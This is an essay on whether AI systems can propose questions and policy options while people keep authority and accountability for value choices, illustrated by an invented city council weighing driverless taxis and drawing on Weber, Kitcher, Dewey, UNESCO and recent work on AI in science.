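# AI as an Aid to Inquiry and Human Responsibility for Value Choices

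## What it means to ask a question, choose an end and answer for a choice

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to suggest hypotheses and research questions, and officials can ask the same systems for a list of policy options. People long regarded coming up with questions and options as their own work, partly because whoever frames a question strongly influences what the answer can be. Philosophers, scientists and scholars of government now disagree about whether people can take such help and still choose what to aim at and answer for the choice afterwards. Much of the disagreement arises because ordinary words, especially "question" and "responsible", have several meanings.

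The differences are easier to see in an invented example. A company asks a city council for permission to run driverless taxis, a decision national law leaves to the council. The councillors have a small staff, money for one study, and an AI system that can read transport reports, draft questions, summarise evidence and rank options. The residents include a wheelchair user who can never get a cab at night, taxi drivers with loans on their cars, and parents on a street that already has too much traffic.

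### Means, ends and facts

An end is what a person or a community aims at, and a means is a way of getting there. The taxis are a means, but the councillors may disagree about whether the end is fewer road deaths, cheap travel for people who cannot drive, or licence fees. Most ends also serve some further end. The council may want fewer private cars because it wants quieter streets, and quieter streets because it wants children to be able to play outside. Reasoning along such a chain is useful, but it does not help much when two chains compete. For example, the council cannot work out from the case for quiet streets how much licence income to give up for them.

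A value choice is a choice between ends, or between ways of weighing them, that the facts alone do not settle. How many collisions the taxis have per million kilometres is a factual question, even if the data are poor and experts disagree about them. But deciding whether a small fall in injuries justifies several hundred drivers losing their livelihoods is a value choice, and two councillors who agree on every figure could still vote differently.

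Technical questions can contain value choices. Evidence can establish the taxis' injury rate, for example, but calling them "safe" also requires somebody to decide what rate is low enough, whether to compare the taxis with an average driver or a careful one, and whether an injury to a pedestrian who never chose to ride should weigh more than an injury to a passenger. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make the same point about research, where choices of method can carry value judgements, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would be costly. So a council that hands "only the technical part" to its staff, or to an AI system, may hand over some value choices without noticing.

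### Two questions about the same taxis

The council could begin by asking "How soon can they run safely?" or "What should our streets be for?" Either question would keep the staff busy for a year, but on largely different work.

According to *Questions*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, many later theories start from Hamblin's 1973 description of a question as setting up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it. A question also has presuppositions, which Belnap and Steel defined in 1976 as statements that must be true for it to have a true answer. For example, "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year. Someone who denies the presupposition gives a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer.

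The direct answers to "How soon can they run safely?" are times, such as next spring or five years from now. The question presupposes that the taxis can run safely at some time, so an engineer who replies "never, in our winters" gives a corrective answer. A resident who says "we don't want them here" neither names a time nor denies the presupposition, since the taxis may well be safe by spring. Her remark has no place in the inquiry, and the chair could thank her and move on without breaking any rule. Yet nobody ever argued for wanting the taxis, which was just the most likely reason for asking how soon they could come.

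The staff would then collect collision records from other cities, results from tests in rain and snow, and the fire service's experience with stalled vehicles. Their report would give a date and some conditions.

"What should our streets be for?" has a different kind of answer, such as moving people quickly, trade, play or a clear path for ambulances. The staff would still need facts, such as who uses the kerb and when, but they would also have to find out what residents want from the street and how they would trade one use against another. The taxis would be one option alongside bus lanes and wider pavements, and the council might refuse them even if they were perfectly safe. This question is slanted too, because "our streets" leaves it unclear whether commuters who drive through from the suburbs have any say. The council would need both inquiries, since even after settling what its streets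 are for, it would still have to know whether the taxis injure people.

### The belief that machines answer and humans ask

For decades, a common view was that people ask the questions and computers answer them. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, an early and influential essay on working with computers, Licklider (1960) expected men to set the goals, "at least in the early years", and to formulate the hypotheses and ask questions, while "the equipment will answer questions". But one of his main aims was for computers to help formulate problems, because some "cannot be formulated without computing-machine aid".

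Kevin Kelly, who helped launch the magazine *Wired*, gave the belief its slogan in *The Technium*: "Machines are for answers; humans are for questions" (Kelly, 2014). He argued that Google was making answers almost free, so really good questions would become scarce and valuable. He thought humans would be better at asking them "for a long time".

Heidari and Mohseni note that AI systems now generate hypotheses as well as run analyses and write papers. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs in which people set only a broad area, and an AI agent wrote the candidate questions and picked one. However, only other AI systems judged how good the results were.

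Kelly's slogan was a claim about ability, and it could stop being true. Whether people *ought* to set the goals is a separate question. Even if an AI system could draft better questions than any councillor, the council would still have to work out who should choose among them.

### The steps of a collective choice

The phrase "choosing the question" is too coarse. Fujimura separates three decisions in automated research: setting the area, formulating and selecting a specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. A public choice needs a finer and longer list of decisions, because people also have to weigh values and somebody has to answer for the outcome.

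| Step | What the council does | What AI could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the area | Takes up driverless taxis, or transport, or the use of street space | Scan residents' complaints and suggest a topic |
| Proposing questions | Collects candidate questions, which nobody has yet adopted | Draft fifty of them |
| Selecting questions | Adopts one or two for study | Rank the candidates, or pick one |
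| Gathering evidence | Commissions data, hears residents, publishes findings | Search, analyse and summarise |
| Weighing values | Compares safety, jobs, access and quiet | Lay out the trade-offs, or apply weights to them |
| Deciding | Votes to admit the taxis, refuse them or run a trial | Recommend a vote, or issue the permit |
| Answering for the result | Explains the vote, takes questions, may lose office | Assemble the record |

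Real councils move back and forth between the steps in this table. Evidence about collisions at night may lead them to ask a new question, and an argument about jobs may lead them to reconsider the choice of area. Separating the steps is still useful, because someone who says "people should stay in control" may mean control over only one of them.

Agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions or options people consider at all, happens mostly in the top three rows. This power is easy to overlook, but an option left off the list cannot win the vote. Suppose the staff ask the AI system for ten candidate questions and receive ten versions of "how soon?" The councillors may then debate all ten carefully and never discuss what the streets are for.

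### An instrument of inquiry or a decision-maker over ends

AI is a tool for inquiry when people use it to find questions, hypotheses, evidence and objections that they then judge for themselves. It is a decision-maker about ends when its output settles what the city will pursue without further human judgement.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI system that performs every task flawlessly, without factual errors or bias, once people have specified the goal, the constraints and its role. Yao stipulates that the system has no right to choose the purposes, rank one group's interests above another's, judge how much reliance on it is too much, or assign responsibility for what follows. Such a system could design the best possible taxi service for any goal the council gave it, but the council would still need to supply the goal. The thought experiment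 shows that excellent performance on specified tasks would not be enough to confer such authority. It does not prove that no machine will ever deserve it, since Yao assumes its absence at the start.

Purposes also have to be translated before a system can work on them. As Yao points out, institutions turn them into eligibility rules, prompts, performance indicators and optimisation targets, and the system operates within those terms. If an analyst at city hall writes "minimise average journey time" into the instructions, the AI system will optimise for that target, and the parents on the busy street will lose out through a decision they had no part in. The analyst will have made a value choice for the city without any right to make it.

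The same software with the same output is an instrument when the councillors read its ranking, argue about it and sometimes overturn it, but it becomes a decision-maker over ends once a standing rule puts the top-ranked option into effect. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, would instead draw the line according to what AI is. On this view AI is a tool, because agency requires forethought and intention that current machines lack, and a tool should stay subject to human purposes. That may be right about intention, but it does not distinguish these two uses, and the council can tell them apart without settling whether software has intentions.

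Harder cases lie in between. Suppose the councillors always vote, but only for the option the system ranked highest. Delegation is handing a task or a choice to AI, with or without the power to take it back. Deference is accepting a judgement because of who or what made it, without understanding the reasons for it. A council delegates without deferring when the system drafts a summary and a clerk checks it against the sources. These councillors have not formally delegated the choice, but they defer to the system's ranking instead of judging the options themselves.

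### Four things that "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the story of a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. According to *Hart on Responsibility*, a chapter on his work, he distinguished four: the duties of a role, the causing of an event, liability, and a person's capacity to be held responsible at all. The dispute about AI requires a slightly different set, which an accident can illustrate. The council admits the taxis, and six months later one of them hits a cyclist in heavy rain.

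The accident had many causes, including the rain, the taxi's software, the unlit junction and the council's vote. Perhaps the AI system's ranking was another, if it placed a question about winter driving eleventh and the councillors read only the first ten. A cause does not have to be a person, and the cyclist needs to know more than the causes to decide whom to complain to.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a choice and bear the consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify what it did to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity. In the taxi case the council is the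 actor, and its forums include the residents and the local newspaper.

Bovens deliberately keeps the definition narrow, so it excludes two things that a council might offer instead of accountability. Publishing every prompt and output from the AI system is transparency, which gives the forum material to work with but doesn't require anyone to justify anything. Holding public meetings before the vote is participation, whereas accountability, in Bovens's sense, comes afterwards. The developers of an AI system can be held to account, but the system itself fits the role of actor badly for a further reason. It can produce an explanation on request, but, as Heidari and Mohseni observe of science, current systems stake no reputation on their claims and nobody can sanction them as a profession sanctions its members.

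Legal liability determines who must pay or be punished under the law. Depending on the jurisdiction, the taxi company or its insurer may owe the cyclist compensation without owing anyone an explanation of why the city let the taxis in. The council might be immune from lawsuits and still have to face a furious public meeting. Blame differs from both liability and the duty to explain, because people usually reserve it for those who had some control over what happened and could have known better. A councillor who trusted the ranking may say that she could not have known about the winter problem. That might lessen the blame, but she still has to explain why she trusted the ranking, because she held the office.

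Authority is the right to make a choice that binds others, and it does not come from being well informed. The taxi company's engineers may know far more about the vehicles than any councillor does, but that gives them no right to decide for the city. Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if an AI system could predict an election result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. The same body normally has both authority and accountability, since residents ask the council for reasons because it had the right to decide. The two can be separated when a ranking that nobody examines determines the choice and the council keeps only the duty to explain it.

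### Four positions

People can accept all of these distinctions and still disagree about where AI belongs among the steps. Their answers fall into four broad positions:

- AI may propose questions, hypotheses and options, as long as accountable people choose among them and decide what to aim at.
- The questions themselves should come from people, so AI should come in only after somebody has worked out what they want to know.
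- AI should serve as a Socratic assistant, a system that examines a person's moral reasoning by asking questions and leaves the verdict to that person.
- AI may make some value choices itself, without a further human judgement on each one.

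## The view that AI may propose questions and people must choose ends

Anyone who thinks AI should propose and accountable people should choose has to explain why this should still hold if AI turns out to have better judgement than people. Part of the explanation predates computers.

### What expertise can settle

In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture at the University of Munich, the sociologist Max Weber discussed Tolstoy's complaint that science is meaningless because it does not tell us what to do or how to live. Weber agreed that science does not tell us this, but argued that it can still do a good deal to help someone who has to choose.

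According to Weber, a teacher can show a student who already holds a position on a practical matter which means she would have to use. If she rejects them, she has to choose between the end and the means. The teacher can also tell her which side effects she must accept along with the end. He can show her which basic outlooks her position could follow from and which it contradicts. In Weber's phrase, by taking the position "you serve this god and you offend the other god". Weber thought that a teacher who did this well would make people give themselves an account of their own conduct, and that he should stop there.

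An AI system could do all of this for the council considering driverless taxis. It could report that no company will serve the outer districts at night without a subsidy, and that a councillor who opposed a tram line because it threatened shopkeepers' jobs cannot consistently ignore taxi drivers' jobs now. The council would still have to decide whether to let the taxis in.

Weber applied the same limit to the choice of what to study. Every science rests on the assumption that its results are "worth being known", which no science can prove. Medicine is based on the assumption that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, but the question of when life is worth living is not part of medicine. Ranking research questions by expected lives saved therefore involves a view about what makes knowledge worth having, and that view will not come from more data.

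He also thought that letting the facts "speak for themselves" was the most unfair way to press a political position on students, who had to attend for the sake of their careers and could not answer back. A ranked list of policy options can have a similar effect, because it looks like a summary of the evidence even when someone's choice of weights determined the order.

Weber's reason for the limit was that ultimate values conflict irreconcilably, so each person must simply decide between them. Many philosophers disagree and think that people can reason about ends and be wrong about them. Even if Weber was right, his argument applies to every expert, human or machine. It shows that evidence alone cannot settle which end to choose, but not that a person must make the choice, since a machine could also choose without proof.

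### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, gave a reason for leaving the choice of ends to people. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of his 1976 book of the same name, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that can ultimately be programmed, while choosing comes from judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. On this distinction, software may decide which taxi to send to which corner, but making a wheelchair user wait longer so that commuters wait less is a choice that requires judgement.

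Weizenbaum was willing to grant that a computer might develop a sense of itself, and even to consider it "a kind of animal", according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). His limits concerned what people *ought* to ask computers to do, as *The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and the book, also shows.

Still, his reason was that computers will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom, which is hard to show for a particular system. Language models can now write about grief or fairness in ways that pass for a thoughtful person's work, so someone who insists that there is no judgement behind the words needs a way of telling. Some councillors also vote with little compassion or wisdom, and nobody concludes that they had no right to vote, so the right to choose seems to come from something other than the chooser's qualities.

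### An argument that assumes better machines

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI does the main work of science better than people can, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less wasted effort, and then ask what people should still do. Better models cannot undermine an argument built on that assumption, though they could undermine many other defences of human control. For example, two university leaders, Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), observe in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* that language models without expert guidance struggle to establish whether a plausible question is really open or worth sustained work. That could change within a year. Al-Hashimi and Jennings recognise this problem and add that the need for human responsibility grows as the systems become more powerful, but they say little about why, beyond remarking that capability without judgement undermines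 trust.

Heidari and Mohseni begin by imagining an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains why its answers are correct. If it provided a vaccine against a new virus, people would use the vaccine, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But somebody would still have to decide what to ask the oracle next, and if it disappeared, nobody could carry on its work. From this they draw a principle about what science is for. Whatever else it aims at, it must aim at "durable, collective human understanding", and that understanding should serve what people want and value.

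They hold that people can know a result by trusting a reliable source but understand it only when they can explain and challenge it. The community must also keep the skills to do so without depending on one AI system. This understanding is collective because no single researcher grasps a whole field, so it is enough for it to be spread across people who can question one another. It lasts only if each generation teaches the next, and an archive of correct findings is not enough to preserve it. Human interests, which the facts do not determine, make some understanding worth pursuing.

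In mathematics, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a large set of new results from an internal model in October 2026, many in a form that proof-checking software can verify. Heidari and Mohseni classify such results as verified but not understood until mathematicians can explain the key ideas and extend the methods to new problems. Other researchers may use the results in the meantime if they say in their papers that the argument depends on something nobody yet understands.

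They defend the principle with three rationales:

- Understanding is an achievement with value of its own, over and above the knowledge it yields.
- Understanding lets a community foresee and repair failures, including failures of the AI it relies on. Someone has to check that a system remains accurate in a new field and is pursuing people's aims, and that check cannot rest wholly on the system itself.
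- A society governs its world only if it can decide together what to pursue, and people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

If engineers could build AI that verifiably pursued human aims, the rationale about repairing failures would be weaker, as Heidari and Mohseni accept, but the others would be just as strong. The argument that people must choose ends has to rest mainly on self-determination. Self-determination also fills a gap left by Weber and Weizenbaum, because it does not depend on people choosing *well*. A city that let a wise outsider choose its ends might get better ends, but it would no longer govern itself.

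### The two-part test

They derive a two-part test from the principle for delegating a research task to AI. The first part, human understanding, permits delegation only if scientists as a community can still make sense of the results for themselves, argue for them and challenge them, and will keep the skills needed to do so. The second part, human direction, requires accountable humans to judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. Institutions and the communities that research affects have authority over its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation, and answer to their colleagues for them. This division is less clear when a choice of method involves a value judgement, and the two groups may then have to decide jointly.

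A use of AI has to pass both parts of the test. If a system's output fixed a country's research budget with no further human judgement, that use would fail even if every statistician understood the system. A laboratory would also fail if it chose its question carefully but then left the whole investigation to a system whose reasoning nobody could follow.

People already depend on experts they do not understand. The council, for example, cannot check the brakes on a taxi. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in such cases some person still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When no human understands an AI system's output, there is no such person to question or hold to account.

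Heidari and Mohseni are less absolute about accountability than the word "human" in the test suggests. Communities decide who has the standing to answer for a claim, and they have changed who has it before. If AI systems could one day take part in the practices through which scientists answer for their work, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny them that standing. The wider community would then have to settle how to share the direction of inquiry with them. Limiting accountability to people therefore reflects present institutions and could change.

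### Choosing a research question

At the start of a project, the test allows AI to propose questions and hypotheses freely, and researchers then choose among them within the priorities set by the affected institutions and communities. For example, a laboratory looking for a drug against a parasite might have 4,000 candidate compounds and enough money to test twenty. An AI system could rank the compounds by likely effect in an afternoon. But the laboratory might prefer a weaker compound that a rural clinic can store without a refrigerator, or one that is safe in pregnancy. The choice depends on whom the laboratory wants to help first, which even a perfect ranking of effects would not settle.

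The obvious rule would be that a human must make the choice. The trouble is that nobody can observe whether a researcher chose a compound or just accepted the one at the top of the list. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask for something that colleagues can check, which is that a named researcher answers for each question the laboratory pursues. Replying to the objection that a perfect AI would already know what people value, they spell out what human direction requires:

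- People set the standards by which they judge the AI's proposals.
- They endorse what they adopt for reasons they can state.
- They keep real authority to reject a proposal.
- They make any overrides openly, so that others can contest those too.

Before the ranking arrives, the director of the parasite laboratory might write down that the drug must survive a week at 35 degrees. If a funder asks why she picked compound 212, "it ranked first" would not be an acceptable answer. She must be able to drop the top compound without losing her grant. If she does drop it, she has to say so, because her reason could be a bad one, such as a friend owning the patent on a rival compound.

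Grant panels, replies to reviewers and job talks already let colleagues ask such questions and see whether the researcher can answer them without AI. Heidari and Mohseni also want authors to read and understand the work on which their choice of question rests, and to distinguish it from work they have only consulted. They also worry that researchers who all ask the same system what to study will converge on fewer topics. They treat this as a reason for caution with current tools, but base the rule itself on human direction.

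Full deliberation takes a lot of time and effort, so they would reserve it for important matters, such as research priorities and the meaning of major findings, rather than hold a public meeting about every compound. They would delegate many routine choices under standards that people maintain. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which choices are routine, and a value choice can easily be mistaken for a routine one, as presumably happened when the analyst entered a target for journey times.

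### Dignity, discernment and democracy

Other defenders of human choice draw a similar line for different reasons. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It allows people to cede control to AI in limited contexts, but they must make that decision themselves, and an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". States should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. As a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and a human should make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse. The Recommendation is based on human rights and the equal, inherent dignity of every person. Dignity in this sense does not depend on intelligence, so the development of more intelligent AI would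 not be a reason to change the rule.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by its offices for doctrine and for culture and education, starts from the Christian view that intelligence is a gift and an essential aspect of how God created humans in his image. LaPresse's news report on the note, *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025), quotes its claim that AI is unable "to replicate moral discernment". The Vatican wants people to judge each application of AI separately, by whether it promotes human dignity, the vocation of the human person and the common good. It also invokes subsidiarity, the principle that responses should come from the appropriate level of society, including families and individual users as well as governments. Someone who rejects the theology can still accept the dignity test, but would need another argument for the claim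 that machines cannot discern.

In *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* (2026), John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, argues from popular sovereignty that AI cannot decide which questions are worth asking or which outcomes are worth pursuing. He wrote the article after an OpenAI model took less than a week to solve a mathematical problem that had stumped scientists for decades. His examples include how a democracy should balance surveillance against civil liberty, and what justice requires of a very unequal society. He argues that no pattern in the data will settle these questions because none of them has a single solution, and that democracy depends on citizens continuing to take part in working them out.

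The claim that AI "cannot decide" is doubtful if it refers to ability. An AI agent picked its own research question in each of the five automated runs that Fujimura reported, and a machine can select one solution to a problem even when several are defensible. Palfrey's claim about citizens is more convincing. If people stop forming opinions and use generated ones instead, democracy loses something even when the generated opinions are good. This is close to Heidari and Mohseni's third rationale, extended from scientists to everyone.

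These grounds lead to different judgments in particular cases. If a woman lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her marriage, Palfrey's argument barely applies to her, since she is not making a collective choice. The Vatican's argument does apply, because she has handed over moral discernment. On UNESCO's terms, much depends on whether she ceded the decision freely and in a limited way, and whether she can take it back. If a town votes to let an AI system set the order of its road repairs for a year, with a councillor answerable for the result, UNESCO's text could allow it, and the Vatican's test would depend on how the repairs affect people. Palfrey might accept it too, but he would have reason to worry if the town renewed the arrangement for ten years and nobody attended the meetings.

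### The cost in lives

Heidari and Mohseni raise the objection to their own view that if AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research would mean more deaths. They add that medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Perhaps individuals may do science for the sake of understanding, but why should funders pay for slower science while patients die?

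Their first reply is that the framework governs what scientists may record as *understood*, and society may use a technology before scientists understand it. AI may propose a treatment, and doctors may give it to patients once clinical trials show that it works, while others try to explain it. Doctors used general anaesthesia in this way for more than a century, and they still use lithium like this. The reply answers much of the objection, but only for the period after the trials. Much of the delay could come earlier, because under the framework researchers should also understand a method before they adopt it and keep the final judgement on what their results mean.

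The second reply is that using what nobody understands also has a drawback, since people lose the ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. This is fair, but it doesn't show which drawback is greater. Most patients would probably accept a single well-tested drug that nobody understands. The reply is more convincing for a whole medical system that relies on unexplained results, where one hidden error could affect many treatments at once.

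The third concerns an extreme case, in which human survival could require people to rebuild or replace the systems they depend on. A society needs some people who could do that, but it probably doesn't need every laboratory to work at human speed. The case therefore supports preserving skills more than slowing any particular search for a cure.

The last reply is a concession. When speed matters enough, researchers may suspend or defer the understanding part of the test and leave even the investigation and interpretation wholly to AI. Heidari and Mohseni attach four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the affected parties or their legitimate representatives must decide on the suspension democratically, the researchers must disclose it, and the results must get priority for later study. People must still direct the research throughout. The democratic condition is the hardest to meet,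 because a vote takes time in an epidemic. A legislature could set the criteria in advance, as some do for emergency powers, although Heidari and Mohseni do not work this out.

They admit that explaining results that already work still takes money away from finding new ones. But nearly all of this cost comes from the part of the test that requires understanding. Someone could drop that part and still hold that people must choose which diseases to work on, a choice that takes a committee a few weeks and slows the laboratory very little. Human direction can also lead to deaths when the committee chooses badly, for instance because a rich country's patients have better lobbyists. The requirement to set standards and give reasons in public is meant to address this, but it would help only if the neglected patients, or somebody who speaks for them, had a way to object.

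### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can protect an automated system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. When something goes wrong, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and they got much of the blame.

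This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a named human to answer for each choice. Suppose a research funder receives 900 AI-ranked proposals a month, and one programme officer signs for them all, with about ten minutes for each. When a project turns out to be worthless or dangerous, the funder can point to her signature and blame her, even though nobody really chose the project.

Heidari and Mohseni partly answer this with their requirements, and they say that real authority to reject a proposal guards against rubber-stamping. If the officer set the standards, understood the proposal and could have turned it down, she had control, and it is fair to ask her for reasons. Their answer therefore depends largely on whether she has these powers in practice.

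Yao observes that an opt-out means little when using it leads to delay, worse service or suspicion. The programme officer may have formal permission to override the ranking, but she risks more by doing so than by following it. If she follows it and the project fails, she did what everybody does, whereas if her own choice fails, she has to explain why she thought she knew better. The demand for open overrides could make this worse, because it draws attention to her disagreements and not to her agreements. Heidari and Mohseni partly correct for that by also requiring reasons for what she *accepts*. But an AI system can write those reasons for her in seconds, so somebody has to question her in person from time to time.

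She also needs enough skill to see that a proposal is bad. The human understanding part of the test matters even to people who don't value understanding for its own sake, because someone who cannot assess a proposal cannot really reject it. Yao adds that every successful delegation may remove another chance to practise governing it. An officer who judged proposals well in her first year may judge them poorly after five years of signing them, even though her job description has not changed.

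None of the listed powers gives the officer more time to judge proposals. Heidari and Mohseni see the same problem in peer review and would cap the number of papers each author may submit so that human reviewers can keep up. Similarly, if the officer can properly judge only forty proposals a month, the funder should hold her responsible for only forty, and either hire more people or admit that it has delegated the rest.

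Even then, some failures would be beyond her control, such as a flaw in the model that she had no means of detecting. Heidari and Mohseni address their recommendations to the scientific community and concede that AI companies are not bound by its norms in the same way. UNESCO's text is more useful here because it assigns responsibility to everyone involved in making or using a system, according to their role. Under this rule, the officer would be responsible for her judgement and the developer for the flaw.

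The required powers therefore answer Elish's objection when the choices are few and important and the person has time for them, as when a council sets its research priorities for the year. They do not answer it when the person must approve a fast stream of small proposals. An institution such as a funder could find out which situation it is in by slipping a few deliberately bad proposals into the AI's ranking, as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanners to see whether the screeners notice. If the officer signs the bad proposals too, her signature is not evidence that anybody made a choice. A record without rejections proves little without such a test, since the AI's proposals may all have been good.

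## The view that the questions themselves should come from people

A funder could refuse to let AI write the questions a programme officer considers, instead of testing whether she really judges the ones it gives her. Branas and Levine (2026), medical researchers who welcome AI in research, propose a similar rule for science in *AI and authorship*. Their rule would leave much of the work to AI but keep "the originating research question and final evidentiary judgment" of every published paper human-led.

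Branas and Levine would let AI search the literature and find gaps in it, generate hypotheses, select methods, write code and analyse data. They would require people to come up with the initial idea, define the objective, "seed" the research questions, judge whether the study is feasible and useful, draw the final conclusions and recommend what to do about them. They say this goes further than many journals' rules, notably because authors would have to construct their own questions. Approving a question at the end of a process that machines had mostly directed would not be enough.

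The list seems to contradict itself. A hypothesis is a possible answer to a question, so a system that suggests "the taxis brake late on ice" has also suggested asking whether they do. One of Branas and Levine's own examples suggests a way to resolve this. In CAR T cell therapy, doctors engineer a patient's immune cells to attack a target on a tumour, and AI models can search public datasets and nominate targets for scientists to validate. Somebody had already asked which target would work, and the AI proposed answers. On this reading, the rule is that a person has to ask first. This works less well for gaps in the literature. If a system reports that nobody has studied whether driverless taxis stop for wheelchair users at night, it has in effect supplied the question before the researcher asks it.

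### The grounds for a human origin

Branas and Levine argue that people should ask the questions mainly because science needs independent inquiry. They see science as an evolutionary system in which many groups work separately and evidence selects among their results. If those groups rely on similar AI systems trained on similar data, their work will converge, and they will be less likely to catch one another's errors. Branas and Levine add that diversity simulated inside one machine cannot replace people who really disagree. They accept the slower pace of human questioning because they think many discoveries come from failed attempts and conceptual quarrels that look like waste.

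This is a good reason to worry about all of science using the same tool, but it gives one researcher little reason to avoid AI for one question. It is also a stronger argument for drawing questions from varied sources than for having people come up with them. A field in which every laboratory followed the same famous professor would have the same problem, and a dozen sufficiently different AI systems might cause less of it. Heidari and Mohseni think more capable systems might avoid the narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

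Branas and Levine also argue that the most original advances break with earlier assumptions, and that systems trained on the scientific past are the least likely to produce them. They fear a spiral in which machines recycle what they have learned and researchers then study the output. Their argument depends on what AI can do, and it became harder to defend a month after they published, when OpenAI released its large set of new mathematical results. Producing new results is different from asking new questions, but researchers also learn from the scientific past, and some of them still break with it.

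Their remaining reason would apply even if AI could be original. They regard a scientific paper as a record of human choices about what mattered, what to test and what to believe, and they do not want AI to leave that record without an author. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* reaches a similar view by elimination. In its account, once software does the statistics and language models help with the writing, scientists are distinguished chiefly by their ability to formulate original questions and notice neglected ones. This is a risky way to define authorship, because less is left to scientists whenever machines improve, and Fujimura's agent was already writing candidate questions.

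Where a question comes from might also matter for tracing errors. *Scientific slop*, a paper on generative AI in genomics, compares citation to a chain of custody and warns that AI-generated hypotheses "sever the link between claim and cognitive source". Researchers can ask a colleague why she suspects a particular gene, but they may never work out why a model proposed it. Branas and Levine would require authors to disclose the tool, its version and what they used it for, which would identify the source but not explain why it produced the hypothesis. But many human hunches also come without recoverable reasons, and colleagues judge them by how well they survive testing.

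### Choosing a question as a value choice

Branas and Levine count "deciding what matters" as human work but say little about why. The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a fuller argument in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). As Heidari and Mohseni report it, he holds that human interests, not the facts, determine which findings are significant. There are more truths about the taxis than anyone could write down, including how long each one waits at every red light and what colour coats its passengers wear. Collision rates are worth studying because people don't want to be hit. So anyone who chooses between studying collisions and studying night-time access is deciding whose concerns the city will know more about.

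The choice of question is easy to miss once there is an answer. An essay in The Conversation gives the example of a government's list of recommended school vaccines. The list depends on answers to earlier questions about the goals of public health and the balance between benefit and risk, though it looks like a plain result.

Kitcher thinks the people affected should deliberate together to decide what is significant. That counts against leaving the choice to an AI system, but equally against a professor who thinks up a question alone. Her question would satisfy Branas and Levine's rule, although the taxi drivers and the parents on the busy street had no more say in it than if an AI system had written it.

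John Dewey, the American pragmatist, gave a different reason for thinking that inquiry involves value choices. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and related works, he argued that people revise their ends while they study the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman who finds out that ice cream is giving her stomach aches. She considers giving it up, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind, and thinks through what each would be like. If she settles on lactose-free ice cream, her end has changed along with her means, because she now wants something slightly different and knows why.

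The same could happen to the council. It asks how soon the taxis can run safely and learns that no company will serve the outer districts at night without a subsidy. Some councillors realise that they wanted the taxis only so that people without cars could get home. A better question would then be how to get those people home, perhaps with a late bus. A council that had left the whole study to an AI system and read only the date it gave would have missed the finding that prompted this new question.

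In a passage that McDonald quotes, Dewey also wrote that people show how much they value an end more by the care they take over the means than by what they say about it. By that standard, a council that praises accessibility but spends its only research budget on launch dates values accessibility less than it says. But nothing in Dewey's argument makes the first question especially important. If ends keep changing during an inquiry, people need to be involved throughout, not only in writing the opening question.

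### Questions that never come up

Choosing a question can also be an exercise of power. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who studied power in American towns by looking at who won particular decisions. They argued that people also have power when they sustain values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public debate. When this works best, no decision on the issue is ever made, so a researcher who looks only at decisions will miss this use of power.

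Bachrach and Baratz take one example from Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. A citizens' commission there did not veto the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. But Dahl had also observed that the mayor was skilled at guessing what the commission would support. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that he never proposed anything it would oppose, which would have left the same record of votes.

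A shortlist of questions can hide power in the same way. If all ten candidates are versions of "how soon?", the minutes will not show that anybody lost. This can happen without anyone planning it. Bachrach and Baratz noted that people who dominate a town may be unaware of it because no one has ever seriously challenged them. The taxi company might benefit from the list without having influenced it, because most of the transport reports the system had read were about launching new services.

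The argument shows that whoever writes the list has power over the outcome, which is a reason to care who writes it and whether others can add to it. But everyone involved in New Haven was human, so the argument does not show that a list written by the mayor's staff is safer than one written by a machine.

### How sure to be that the taxis are safer

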